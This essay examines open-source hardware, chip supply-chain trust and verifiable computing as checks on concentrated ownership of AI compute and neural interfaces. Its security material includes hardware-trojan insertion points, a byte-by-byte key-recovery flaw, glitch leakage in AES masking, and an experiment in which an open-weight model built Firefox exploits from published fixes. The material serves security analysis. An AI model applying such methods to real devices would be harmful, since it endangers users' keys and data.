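# Open-source hardware and verifiable computing as a defence against centralised control of AI and neural interfaces

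## What open hardware and verifiable computing are

Open-source hardware is hardware whose design files anyone may study, change, make and sell. The *Definition* published by the Open Source Hardware Association (OSHWA) is the standard wording. It requires the files in the form an engineer would use to edit them, so a print-ready drawing alone does not count. Verifiable computing is a family of methods that let an untrusted machine return a result with a proof that takes less computation to check than redoing the work. Some engineers and writers want to combine the two, hoping that people who rely on computers for AI, and perhaps one day on a device wired to the brain, will not have to trust the few companies and states that make and run those machines. The most ambitious of them want everyone to be able to make their own chips.

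The proposal grew out of several older causes. Richard Stallman started the free software movement in 1983 to give users the right to run, copy and change programs. By 1999 people were asking his GNU Project to take on chip designs too, according to an essay carried by Linux Today. Security research was another source. Andrew Huang, a hardware designer in Singapore, worked with Edward Snowden in the 2010s on whether a device could reveal its user to a state. In bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x* (2026), Huang traces the Betrusted project to that work. Betrusted aims to produce a pocket device simple enough for its owner to inspect. Cryptocurrency made secure hardware more important, because anyone who extracts the key from a digital wallet can take the money. Concern about who owns AI came last, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is among those who have connected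 it to the earlier causes.

Stallman never thought the case for free software applied fully to hardware, because a computer can copy and run a program but cannot turn a chip design into a chip. In *Free Hardware and Free Hardware Designs* (2015), he compared making chips to printing books in 1950. He concluded that a processor mass-produced from a free design in someone else's factory would leave buyers with most of the problems of a nonfree one, and that real freedom in hardware would have to wait for personal machines that can fabricate chips. He still urged engineers to publish their designs, so that several companies could make the same part and outsiders could search it for faults and back doors.

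### From a description to a device

The designers of a small security chip that holds a secret key and signs messages with it begin with a specification, which lists the chip's functions and the ready-made blocks they will buy in. They then write register-transfer-level code (RTL), a program-like text that sets out what the circuit does on each tick of the chip's clock. A line of RTL might state that when the "sign" signal is on, the next piece of the message moves into the cipher unit. The designers simulate the code, and sometimes prove properties of it, before going further. At this stage they can see and change everything except the insides of some bought-in blocks. Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026), in *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, point to those blocks as a way for a back door to enter the design from the outset.

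Synthesis software then translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. It picks the gates from a library of standard cells, which are small ready-drawn circuits such as an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Hardly anyone reads a netlist. Engineers instead run an equivalence checker, a program that checks whether the netlist and the RTL describe the same behaviour. Someone who tampers with the synthesis software can therefore change the chip without changing the RTL, and if they also tamper with the checker, the engineers may never notice. Other software adds test circuits through which the factory can read the chip's internal state. Hashmat and colleagues note that a hidden test port would expose that state to an attacker too.

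The next step is layout, in which software places the cells on a rectangle of silicon and routes the wires between them. Layout requires a process design kit (PDK) from the foundry, the factory that makes chips to other people's designs. The kit contains rules for how thin and how close together the shapes may be, electrical models of the transistors, and usually the cell library. For more than twenty years, foundries released PDKs only under non-disclosure agreements. Edwards reports in *Google/SkyWater and the Promise of the Open PDK* that the American foundry SkyWater, with Google's money, put the kit for its 130 nm process online in July 2020, the first time anyone had published a complete PDK. The 130 nm figure identifies the node, or generation of manufacturing. Smaller numbers mean denser and more efficient chips, and 130 nm dates from about 2001.

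With an open process design kit, one person can now take a chip from RTL to finished layout. The aesc-silicon project does this with a single command, using a 130 nm kit from the German institute IHP. If the kit is not open, a team can publish its RTL but must keep the layout private. *Trust Everything* puts three well-known projects, OpenTitan, Caliptra and XiangShan, in this half-open class.

The design house sends the layout to the foundry as a file, usually in GDSII format. The foundry uses it to make a mask set, the patterned plates through which light prints the design on a silicon disc called a wafer. The customer pays for a mask set once per design. Small customers split the cost by joining a shared run, in which one mask set holds many designs; GF180MCU PDK's *Manufacturing* lists three such routes for a single 180 nm process. The foundry then builds up the chip by repeatedly depositing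 material, printing a pattern on it and etching parts of it away.

A foundry has to see the entire layout to make a chip. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) lists those who could alter that layout as anyone who intercepts the file on its way, anyone who breaks into the foundry's submission portal, and any single employee with access to the intermediate files. An attacker need only swap one standard cell for another from the same library, and the rest of the production line will process the altered file as usual. Engineers call a hidden, deliberate change that makes a chip leak information, fail or come under someone else's control a hardware trojan. *LLMs and the Future of Chip Design* (2024) adds that a flaw found after fabrication is usually impossible to repair, and that a dishonest foundry can copy a design or make extra chips. Copying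 and overproduction matter less to people who give their designs away.

After a saw cuts the wafer into separate dies, other companies often test and package them. *EVHA* (2022), an overview of visual methods for inspecting chips, includes packaging firms and test facilities among the possible attackers. They work with finished silicon, so swapping a die would be easier for them than redrawing one. The type of package also determines what the owner can check later. Black plastic hides the die completely, but many phone chips come in packages that leave the back of the silicon bare. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, photographed the circuits through the silicon with a modified digital camera. The label on the outside proves very little. Huang once dissolved the casings of a batch of microSD cards, all marked with the same brand and capacity, and found many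 different chips inside.

Finally, an assembler solders the chip to a board and someone loads the firmware, the built-in software that starts a device and runs its parts. The signing chip's secret key is also loaded at this stage, unless the chip generates its own. Whoever is allowed to update the firmware can change what the device does throughout its life, and in most products that is only the manufacturer. Huang and a colleague, Sean Cross, encountered this problem when they built an open laptop called Novena. In bunniestudios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, Huang reports that no modern computer will start without running several closed firmware programs before the owner's first instruction. Couriers, customs officers and warehouse staff then handle the finished device and could tamper with it. An attacker with none of those jobs could buy the product, tamper with it, put it back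 in its box and return it to the shop, which would sell it to the next customer.

### Open, auditable, verified, controlled by its owner

People discussing open hardware tend to conflate four properties, though real products exist with almost any combination of them. A device is open if anyone may read and reuse its design. It is auditable if an outsider can check it, verified if someone has checked that particular device, and controlled by its owner if the owner decides what it runs.

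Novena's makers published its design, but its buyers still had no practical way to verify the chips inside. After building it, Huang concluded that open hardware is "precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware", meaning that one has no inherent reason to trust either. Software can be checked with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes drastically if a single character of the file changes. Experts review a program once and publish its hash, and every user can then quickly confirm that their copy is the one the experts reviewed. Chips have no equivalent, so an owner has to inspect the chip itself, and the microscopes that can resolve every transistor either destroy the chip or are the size of a building.

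Verification can also be partial. An owner of the Baochip-1x, Huang's mostly open security chip, can count its memory blocks with an infrared camera and compare the number with the published source. bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* explains that this rules out a secret extra block of memory. The camera cannot resolve individual logic gates, so the owner learns nothing definite about them.

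Apple's servers for AI requests, which it calls Private Cloud Compute, are largely auditable but not open. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can download the software of each release, run it in a virtual machine on a Mac, read the source code of some components, and earn up to $1 million for finding a serious flaw. Apple licenses that source code only for analysis, so nobody may build a rival service from it. Apple also does not publish the designs of the servers' chips, and users have no control over what the servers run.

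OpenTitan shows that a chip's design can be open while the buyer of the device has no control over the chip. OpenTitan is a root of trust, a small chip that serves as the fixed starting point for checking that a device is running the intended code. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) describes a chain of trust built up from that point. The chip's RTL, the code that describes its logic, is public. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* uses "owner" to mean whoever may sign code for the chip. To transfer ownership, the old owner signs a command to unlock the chip and endorses the new owner's keys. The chip drops the old keys once the new owner's software has started successfully. The specification also includes a "Fixed Owner" version, in which the manufacturer installs one owner and disables transfer. Someone who buys a laptop with that version can read the chip's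 logic but cannot replace its software. OpenTitan has been shipping in Chromebooks since early 2026. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) presents ownership transfer as a way to be "in full control of your own update schedule", but does not state who holds the keys in a Chromebook.

The field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is nearly the opposite. It is a mass-produced chip whose logic has no fixed function until the buyer configures it by loading a file. The buyer chooses the circuit, but the silicon stays closed, as it does in the Xilinx part that Huang picked for Betrusted's processor. Stallman separates the levels of design, so the circuit loaded into an FPGA can be free even if the cells it connects are not. OSHWA likewise requires a project to specify which portion of its design it is releasing. Buyers of a product advertised as "open" should therefore check which portion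 the word covers.

### Verifiable computing, TEEs, open-weight models and neural interfaces

The chips that an owner can hope to inspect are slow by the standards of AI, so most versions of the proposal also need a way to use fast chips that the owner does not trust. Verifiable computing is one such way. It relies on the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, a computer may need years to find the two prime factors of a long number, but it can multiply them almost instantly to confirm the answer. Modern proof systems extend this to general programs. The machine doing the work, called the prover, turns the steps of the computation into a large set of equations and derives a short proof from them. The verifier tests that proof at randomly chosen points, where a false result would almost certainly fail. If the proof also hides the prover's private inputs,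 it is a zero-knowledge proof. Proving a result takes the prover far more computation than just running the program. Verifiable computing also does not hide the user's data from the prover, and the user still needs one trustworthy machine to check the proof, because a malicious chip could report that a bad proof had passed.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor meant to keep programs and data secret even from the machine's operator. Before sending it anything, the user's device asks for an attestation, a statement signed by the chip that identifies the chip and the software it is running. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, attestation is needed because a user's device ordinarily cannot confirm which software an AI service is running, even if the service uses only open-source software. Attestation gives much weaker assurance than a mathematical proof, since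 the user has to trust that the manufacturer built the chip correctly and kept the signing keys safe. Huang observes that the user has to trust the vendor, but the vendor does not give the user access to the keys. The Betrusted project objects that a secure enclave does not stop malicious software or hardware from recording the keyboard and screen.

An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with the user's input. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its file and run it, given enough hardware. Once a user has downloaded a copy, the company that trained the model cannot withdraw it, alter it or read what the user types into it. Many publishers withhold the training data, so users can adjust such a model by training it further but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Open-weight models are also hard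 to audit, because nobody can work out everything a model will do by reading its billions of numbers.

A neural interface is a worn or implanted device that records from the nervous system or stimulates it. One that connects to the brain is also called a brain-computer interface. In a typical recording device, electrodes pick up faint voltages, a chip amplifies and digitises them, and a radio or cable carries the data to a computer, where software decodes them into cursor movements or words. These chips pass through a foundry and a packaging plant like any others, and most run firmware that someone other than the user may be entitled to update. A person with an implant cannot inspect it with a camera and needs a surgeon to replace it. Betrusted's makers describe the path between a machine and its user, from screen to eye and from finger to key, as a gap that will remain until people can encrypt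 data directly to and from their brains. A neural interface could in principle close that gap, but the data would then be unprotected on a chip inside the user's head.

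## Deciding what the hardware should protect against

Anyone who wants trustworthy hardware first has to decide whom it should protect them from. Counting a chip's memory blocks with an infrared camera does not protect against an AI company closing a user's account. Running open-weight models on a home server avoids that risk, but does not protect against a back door in the server's processor. Two arguments, one moderate and one strong, have shaped what people ask of open hardware. Vitalik Buterin made the moderate one in his September 2025 essay *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability*. The strong one appears mostly in online discussions, and txrx0000, a pseudonymous user of the programmers' forum Hacker News, stated it unusually fully in mid-2026.

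### Buterin's argument for open systems

Buterin's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People depend on digital systems for more and more of their lives.
2. Whoever makes a closed system keeps lasting leverage over the people who depend on it.
3. Parties who distrust each other can all know that a system is secure only if it is open to all of them.
4. So the systems people depend on should be open and verifiable from the chip upwards, starting with uses that need security more than speed.

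The claim about leverage is right, but secrecy is only one source of it. A maker also gains leverage by holding the update keys, as with the "Fixed Owner" version of OpenTitan, or by running the servers a product needs. In *Why AI hardware needs to be open*, Ayah Bdeir complains that buyers of sealed AI devices become mere consumers, who wait for updates and adapt to whatever features arrive. That complaint is largely about control too. A closed product gives its maker little leverage over a customer who can easily switch to another. Removing the leverage therefore requires a published design, user control of the device, and an alternative that users can switch to.

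The claim about mutual distrust is too strong. If two rival governments want to rely on the same encryption chip, and one of them designed it and keeps the design secret, the other has to take its word that the chip is secure. But the designers could let every party read the design without letting anyone copy it, much as Apple lets researchers read some of its server code. An open licence would also let each party order its own copies from a factory it trusts. Under either arrangement, the delivered chip may still differ from the design, which is the problem Huang ran into with Novena. Even after inspectors find flaws in a design, they may be unable to show that none remain.

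Buterin's near-term goal needs only a slow chip, because signing a payment or unlocking an encrypted message takes very little computation. That makes the proposal practical but limits how much independence it offers. Someone who signs messages on an open device but writes them with a rented AI model still depends on the AI company. Buterin was more ambitious in an earlier essay, where he expected AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people and called brain-computer interfaces a "first natural step" towards working with it more closely.

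### The argument for owning the whole stack

The strong argument begins where that earlier essay left off, with machines that become part of their users. txrx0000 moves from there to a demand about manufacturing:

1. Phones and computers already extend the mind, and they are moving closer to it, from the desk to the pocket and eventually to the neural interface.
2. Most people do not control the software or hardware of these devices, so someone else owns part of their mind.
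3. Democracy, like any negotiation, can exist only among parties with similar capabilities.
4. Owning a device means commanding everything needed to make it, from electricity generation and chip fabrication to firmware and neural networks.
5. So each person needs the means to build a whole computer, either in their own house or somewhere in their own city.

The description of phones is fair, since most owners cannot replace the system software on theirs. A person who relies on a phone for memory and judgement suffers if somebody manipulates it, whether or not the phone is literally part of their mind. But dependence comes in degrees. A rented chatbot poses a very different risk from a closed chip in the skull, because a person can stop using the chatbot.

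The claim about democracy needs far more support. The commenter compares people without computing power to orangutans, which may be clever enough to drive a golf cart but are not citizens of any democracy. But unlike an orangutan, a person with a slow laptop can bargain, because they can vote, sue, strike and organise. Democracies have always contained enormous differences in wealth, education and firepower, and the powerful have accepted limits on their power partly because they needed everyone else as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. The argument would be much stronger if it added the premise that AI will end this need. Even then, the commenter would have to specify how small the gap in capability must be, and says only that it "must be very small".

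People can own a bicycle in the ordinary sense without being able to smelt steel. There is reason to ask more of a computer, because a supplier might tamper with it or refuse to sell the next one. Inspection helps with tampering, and spare machines and competing suppliers help with refusal. None of these remedies requires the owner to be the manufacturer. In bunnie studios' *Archive for the ‘open source’ Category*, Huang recounts that critics of his open laptop told him he should have built his own processor and storage drive. He had worked in the chip business and took the idea seriously before he came to doubt it. Anyone who designs a processor still has to trust a foundry to make it. Avoiding that means owning a foundry, but the owner then needs its machines, chemicals and control software, and the argument has no stopping point.

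Even a resident who gets chips from a factory in their own city has to trust the people who run it. The commenter accepts that for now people can make computers only "as a society". If buyers have to trust somebody's factory, it matters more how many independent factories exist and whether one government or company could put pressure on them all. The premises therefore support a weaker conclusion, that several manufacturers in different countries should be able to make the same open design and buyers should be able to check what they get. Stallman urged engineers to publish their designs for much the same reason. Even this weaker goal would be expensive, since each design needs a mask set or a share of one. Some AI safety researchers would also object because they want a few gatekeepers to be able to stop dangerous uses of powerful chips.

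The comment ends by arguing from evolution that whatever reproduces survives, and that two people can make a brain but not a computer. The commenter expects people who depend on computers to choose to have fewer children, so that religions or authoritarian governments take over getting them to reproduce, unless individuals can also make the digital part of themselves. The commenter gives no evidence for this prediction. Plenty of things, such as wheat and guide dogs, also survive because others keep making them.

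### Who owns AI computing, and who uses it

Both arguments are urgent largely because a few companies own most of the computers that run AI. According to the research group Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch measures capacity in H100-equivalents, so a chip rated for 2.3 times as many 8-bit calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, counts as 2.3 H100s. Real performance varies with the task. The estimate covers AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, and leaves out the processors in ordinary phones and laptops.

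By late November 2026, Epoch had published no later figure for these companies' share than the 71% estimate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, more than half of the world's capacity at the end of 2026 will have arrived after that estimate. They also give more recent figures for countries, based on where the chips are, regardless of who owns them. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

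Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses "own" loosely, since some data centres have outside co-owners or serve as collateral for loans, and rented chips are counted under the company that rents them out. Google is the largest owner, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total. All Chinese companies together own just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure omits smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts at about 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, though the true number could be less than half or more than twice that.

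Using capacity means running one's own research, training or services on it, whoever owns the chips. Cloud companies own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Capacity used, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
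|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The range for DeepMind is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and products such as advertising. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the time, which would give the five developers 38%. That estimate is based on companies taking three months to install the chips they bought. If they took six months, about 12 million were running, and the developers' share was about half.

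So use is less concentrated than ownership, but the gap may close. OpenAI and Anthropic together used between 15% and 20% of the world's running capacity at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start at 20% and grow a third faster than the world total each year, which would double their share in two and a half years and bring it to about 80% within five. Their spending is rising fast. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year.

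People at home who use AI without owning the hardware it runs on can lose access to it. Anthropic can close a Claude user's account, or the companies that own the chips can stop renting them to Anthropic. Some of those companies, including Google and SpaceX, also compete with Anthropic by developing their own models. In 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Governments can also intervene in data centres on their territory. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) cites an Epoch count of just over 60 very large AI data centres, finished or under construction, with capacity equal to about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing.

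These figures support Buterin's worry about leverage, but they do not show that people are already at the owners' mercy. Anyone can download an open-weight model only months behind the best closed ones and run it on chips rented from a smaller company. The figures also show a gap in the argument for making computers at home. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or roughly one for every 400 people on Earth, so nobody could run a large model on an equal share. Data centres are powerful because they combine many chips. People who wanted to match one would have to pool their machines, and someone would have to decide who used them and for what.

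### Neural interfaces and permanent dictatorship

*A new x-risk factor* (Rafferty, 2020), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that neural interfaces could make totalitarian rule permanent. Dictatorships often fall because citizens or officials secretly turn against them. An interface that reads emotions and intentions could expose these people before they act. One that stimulates the brain could punish disloyal thoughts, or prevent them by making a person unable to feel anger at the state. Nuclear weapons would deter invasion. Democracies would still occasionally become dictatorships, but no dictatorship would become democratic again, so free countries would disappear one by one.

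The argument depends heavily on the claim that no dictatorship would become free again. Suppose that in each century a free country has a probability *p* of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a probability *r* of becoming free. In the long run, the fraction of countries that are free settles at *r*/(*p* + *r*). If *r* is zero, every country ends up a dictatorship, however small *p* is. But if *p* is 10% and *r* is only 5%, the fraction settles at a third.

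Several replies to the essay gave reasons to think that *r* would stay above zero. One reader pointed out that dictators die and change their minds. Rafferty had given Romania as an example of a totalitarian government that fell to a popular uprising, but the same reader described its fall as a coup by the security services, with the protests as a backdrop. Another noted that a nuclear war or a famine could destroy the regime. A third thought that people might learn to think forbidden thoughts in ways the device did not punish, and added that the danger requires cheap, precise, two-way interfaces for healthy people. Those would probably need surgery, and regulators could restrict them to medicine.

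In a reply, researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre in Oxford, questioned *p* instead. They had looked at the subject every few years and had not found it promising enough to pursue heavily. They suggested that free societies could use the same technology to stabilise themselves. For instance, members of the security forces could swear to uphold the constitution while wearing an interface that others had inspected, and national leaders could prove to each other in the same way that they had no secret weapons programme. Both ideas depend on rivals being able to check the device, which is the situation Buterin has in mind. The researchers also doubted that mind-reading would get so far, because each brain develops its own way of representing complex thoughts.

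Rafferty's essay estimates the risk over the next hundred years by multiplying five guesses: a 70% chance that suitable interfaces become popular, 30% that some government uses them to control its population, 5% that totalitarian rule then spreads worldwide, 90% that it reaches everyone and 90% that it lasts until humanity dies out. The result is 0.85%, which Rafferty rounds to 1%. A less cautious set of guesses gives 5.4%. Rafferty compares the lower result with the economist Bryan Caplan's estimate of a 5% risk of lasting world totalitarianism over a thousand years, or 0.5% per century if spread evenly, and concludes that neural interfaces would nearly double the danger, though both figures are guesses. The reply from Oxford, though sympathetic, considered the 70% too high and the 5% too low, and these corrections would move the total in opposite directions. A later journal version, Rafferty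 (2021), leaves out the estimates and adds a short discussion of defences.

Open hardware would be little use against a government that implants its own devices by force, because people could not choose which device they received. Rafferty also considers a government that takes over devices people chose to have, and in that case the design of the hardware could matter a great deal. If only the manufacturer can update an implant, the government needs to coerce one company, but if each wearer holds the keys, it has to coerce the wearers one at a time. However, Rafferty also suggests that outsiders might free a controlled population by hacking its implants or disabling them with an electromagnetic pulse. An implant built to resist every attacker would resist those rescuers too, and if the government held the keys, good security would help it keep control.

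### Legal and collective remedies

Hardware protects the people who obtain it and know how to use it. The main reason to prefer law or public provision is that they can also protect everyone else, including people who will never think about who made their chips.

Supporters of antitrust action can point to companies that rent computing to AI developers while competing with them. Authorities could require such a company to rent on equal terms, block its mergers or separate its cloud business from its AI laboratory. Users would then have more providers to choose from, which would reduce any one company's leverage without anyone having to inspect a chip. However, cases take years, and the largest data centres have advantages of scale that a court cannot divide among small firms. Breaking up five American companies would also leave most of the machines subject to the US government.

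Public computing addresses scale directly. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), private companies own the majority of AI supercomputers, and their machines have outpaced those of governments and universities. Advocates of public alternatives argue that a large shared machine, open to researchers, small firms and public services, would give people without much capital more computing power than any home computer can. Keeping up would be expensive, since the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every year. The state would also run the machine and could watch users or turn them away. The technical and collective approaches could work together, because attestation and proofs would let users check some of what a public data centre does.

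Privacy law and individual rights can protect people in cases where hardware cannot. Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, told WBUR (2024) that China is investing heavily in brain-computer interfaces and in ways to spy on or disable brains. In her book *The Battle for Your Brain*, she responds to such dangers by defending a right to think freely. Full control over a headset would not help a worker who expects to be sacked for refusing an employer's demand for the data, but a legal right of this kind could.

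Rafferty considers bans on non-medical interfaces, limits on data collection, and treaties modelled on those against land mines and chemical weapons, but doubts most of them would work. This is because neural interfaces need no rare material like enriched uranium that inspectors could track, and governments tend to suspend inconvenient protections in a crisis. Rafferty also cites a prediction that laws on data collection would be proposed but probably not passed, though several American states have since passed laws on neural data. Rafferty is somewhat more hopeful about stigma against non-medical uses. Devices that people already own would keep working if a protective law lapsed, unless the government banned the devices too.

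### What hardware can do about each threat

An owner who holds the signing keys can reject a forced update that spies on them or removes a feature, but rejecting it may also leave a known flaw open. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which Epoch researchers gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but users had not yet received. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. It succeeded against six recent versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each and without human help. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. An owner who controls updates therefore needs a quick way to tell security fixes from other changes, and most owners would have to trust someone else to do that.

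| Threat | What hardware can do | What remains | Legal or collective remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden back door | A public design lets outsiders search for one, and inspection can rule out some changes to a particular chip | Changes too small to see, and flaws that nobody has noticed | Independent testing, and liability for makers who hide access |
| Surveillance by a service | A model on the user's own machine keeps requests private; a trusted execution environment limits what the operator of a rented machine can see | The best closed models run only on their makers' terms, and the user must trust the maker of the protected chip | Privacy law, which also covers people who never change their device |
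| Withdrawal of service | An owned machine with a downloaded model keeps working | Repairs, replacement chips and newer models still come from others | Antitrust action, a duty to serve customers on equal terms, public computing |
| Forced update | If the owner holds the signing keys, nobody else can replace the software | The owner must find and install urgent security fixes | A right to refuse new features while still receiving security fixes |
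| Being outcompeted by owners of more computing | Very little, unless many owners pool their machines | Large data centres keep their advantage of scale | Antitrust action, public computing, taxes on the largest owners |

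## Designing a chip that outsiders can read

A chip's design has several layers, and makers nearly always publish some and withhold others. Each closed layer hides something different, and opening each one has its own drawbacks.

### From the instruction set to the firmware

The instruction set is the list of commands a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers. Makers publish it even for proprietary processors because programmers need it, so a closed instruction set hides very little. But its owner controls who may build compatible processors and with which features. According to Huang's announcement of the Baochip-1x on bunniestudios, the chip designer Arm kept the memory management unit (MMU) out of its low-cost processors to protect the price of its better ones. An MMU gives each program its own view of memory, which stops a malicious app from reading another app's secrets.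 RISC-V, an open instruction set, lets anyone build a processor with an MMU without paying royalties, but the free designs come without a warranty.

Closed RTL can hide honest mistakes as well as back doors. In a 2022 post on bunniestudios, Huang gives the example of a secret key that software cannot read but can overwrite one byte at a time. An attacker can overwrite the bytes in turn, record an encryption after each change, and work backwards, guessing one byte at a time. This recovers a 16-byte key in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, instead of up to 2¹²⁸. Anyone reading the RTL could spot the mistake. Publishing it has a business cost, though, because most startups in this field hope a larger company will buy them, and a buyer will pay less for a design it can already download.

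If the design tools are closed, outsiders cannot repeat the translation from RTL to layout without buying a licence, and they cannot search the tools for tampering. A team funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency, launched a free alternative, OpenROAD, in 2018. One of its developers, Austin Rovinski, recalls in NYU Tandon's *Chips for the Rest of Us* that the team did not expect it to match the commercial tools. OpenROAD has still attracted thousands of users, and free tools are no longer limited to old nodes. *Open Se Cura* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a security chip made with open tools at 16 nm. CrossBar (2026), a company that makes chips with commercial tools, maintains that the open ones still cannot reliably produce competitive chips in high volume.

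A closed PDK forces the designer to keep the layout private. Flashbots' *Trustless TEE update. August 24* criticises the many supposedly open projects that publish only their code, which nobody can compare with the actual chip, and asks for the layout files too. For now, opening this layer means using an older node with much less room for memory. One of Huang's readers thought this was acceptable for a security chip, because trust matters more than speed there and the designer could simply make the chip bigger. Huang replied with a thought experiment in which the big, fully auditable chip costs $200 and a smaller one, open only down to the RTL, costs $5. He expected almost everybody to buy the cheaper one. He is probably right about the market, but someone guarding a large sum of money might reasonably pay the $200.

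Analogue blocks work with continuously varying voltages instead of ones and zeros. They include the voltage regulators, the clock generator and usually the source of randomness from which the chip makes its keys. Keeping the design of the randomness source secret is especially dangerous, because if it could produce only a million different sequences, its output might still pass every ordinary statistical test, but whoever built it could try all the possible keys in moments. Engineers tune analogue blocks to one foundry's process, so the designs are hard to publish without revealing the foundry's secrets and hard to reuse at another foundry.

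Firmware costs nothing to copy, but makers of secure elements, the chips that protect cryptographic keys in phones and bank cards, seldom let outsiders write any. Huang argues that this pushes work into the surrounding software, where attackers have more targets. With open firmware, the customer can fix a fault without waiting for the maker, but becomes responsible for building, testing and certifying the result.

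### Baochip-1x and its closed "wires"

The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the Baochip-1x at 22 nm. Its main processor, an open RISC-V design called VexRiscv, runs at 350 MHz and has an MMU. Four smaller processors handle input and output, and the chip has 2 MiB of working memory and 4 MiB of permanent storage. Huang says the RTL of everything that can compute on data is public. The main bus, which carries data between the processor, memory and other blocks, is closed, as are the USB transceiver, clock generator, voltage regulators and the pads that connect the chip to the outside world. TSMC's confidentiality terms also keep the layout private.

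Huang calls the closed parts "wires" because data should pass through them unchanged. Users can test this by writing random values to memory and reading them back. That would expose a bus that regularly corrupts data, but not one that does so only after a secret signal. If the signal were a particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion random numbers a second would need about 585 years on average to hit it. A malicious bus could also deliver a key correctly while sending a copy somewhere else. Huang accepts that nobody can rule out a back door in these blocks, and bunnie studios describes how a designer could hide extra memory behind a similar "secret knock". The term "wires" fairly describes what the blocks are supposed to do, but an attacker would choose the bus because every secret passes through it.

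CrossBar, which led the design, insisted on a closed commercial bus that had already worked in other chips, because a serious fault in the bus would leave the whole chip useless. Huang used an open bus for his own part of the chip. One of its bugs remained in the finished chip, so the chip has to restart itself once whenever it powers up.

Huang could not have paid for such a chip himself. In 2022, when a startup called Cramium was developing it, he estimated that getting the design into production would cost more than $20 million. CrossBar wanted a security chip with an Arm processor and asked him to advise on open source. He agreed on condition that he could add a processor of his choice and sell a version under his own brand. He chose VexRiscv, which fitted into unused space on the chip. CrossBar says including both processors added only a few cents to the cost of each chip. Both versions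 are made from the same mask set, with the Arm processor disabled in Huang's.

This "hitchhiking", as Huang calls it, gave him a modern chip without venture capital. It also left most decisions to CrossBar, whose engineers chose the bus and set the schedule. CrossBar now proposes "community chips", in which several parties share one design. More small groups could then afford a chip, but they would have to agree on what to build.

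### The alleged flaw in the encryption block

A reader called zach examined the published RTL and commented under Huang's announcement that CrossBar's hardware for AES, a standard cipher, used a form of protection that researchers had known since 2005 to be insecure. The protection is meant to stop side-channel attacks, in which someone measures a chip's power use or radio emissions during many encryptions and works out the key from small differences. NLnet's *SMAesH-Mode* notes that people have demonstrated such attacks from a few metres away.

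The usual defence is masking. The circuit splits each secret bit *y* into two shares, a random bit *y*₁ and *y*₂ = *y* ⊕ *y*₁, where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Each share on its own is random, so handling only one reveals nothing. To multiply two secret bits, however, the circuit has to mix their shares:

*xy* = *x*₁*y*₁ ⊕ *x*₁*y*₂ ⊕ *x*₂*y*₁ ⊕ *x*₂*y*₂

The designer adds a fresh random bit *r* so that no intermediate result depends on a secret. But signals arrive at slightly different times. If *r* is late, a wire can briefly carry a wrong value, which engineers call a glitch. Here that value is *x*₁*y*₁ ⊕ *x*₁*y*₂, which equals *x*₁*y*, so the power the wire draws depends on the secret bit *y*.

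OpenTitan's AES block uses a stronger method, domain-oriented masking. It combines *r* with each of the mixed terms, *x*₁*y*₂ and *x*₂*y*₁, and holds the results in registers until the next clock tick, so *r* is always in place before the circuit adds anything else. According to Google, this takes about five ticks for each round of AES, compared with one for the unmasked version.

Huang replied that he had neither designed nor reviewed CrossBar's block and could believe zach was right. His own software encrypts on the VexRiscv processor instead and mixes in dummy operations to confuse an attacker, a technique he calls chaffing. Zach doubted it would stop a determined attacker, who might identify the dummies statistically and discard them. Both wanted to see someone try such an attack.

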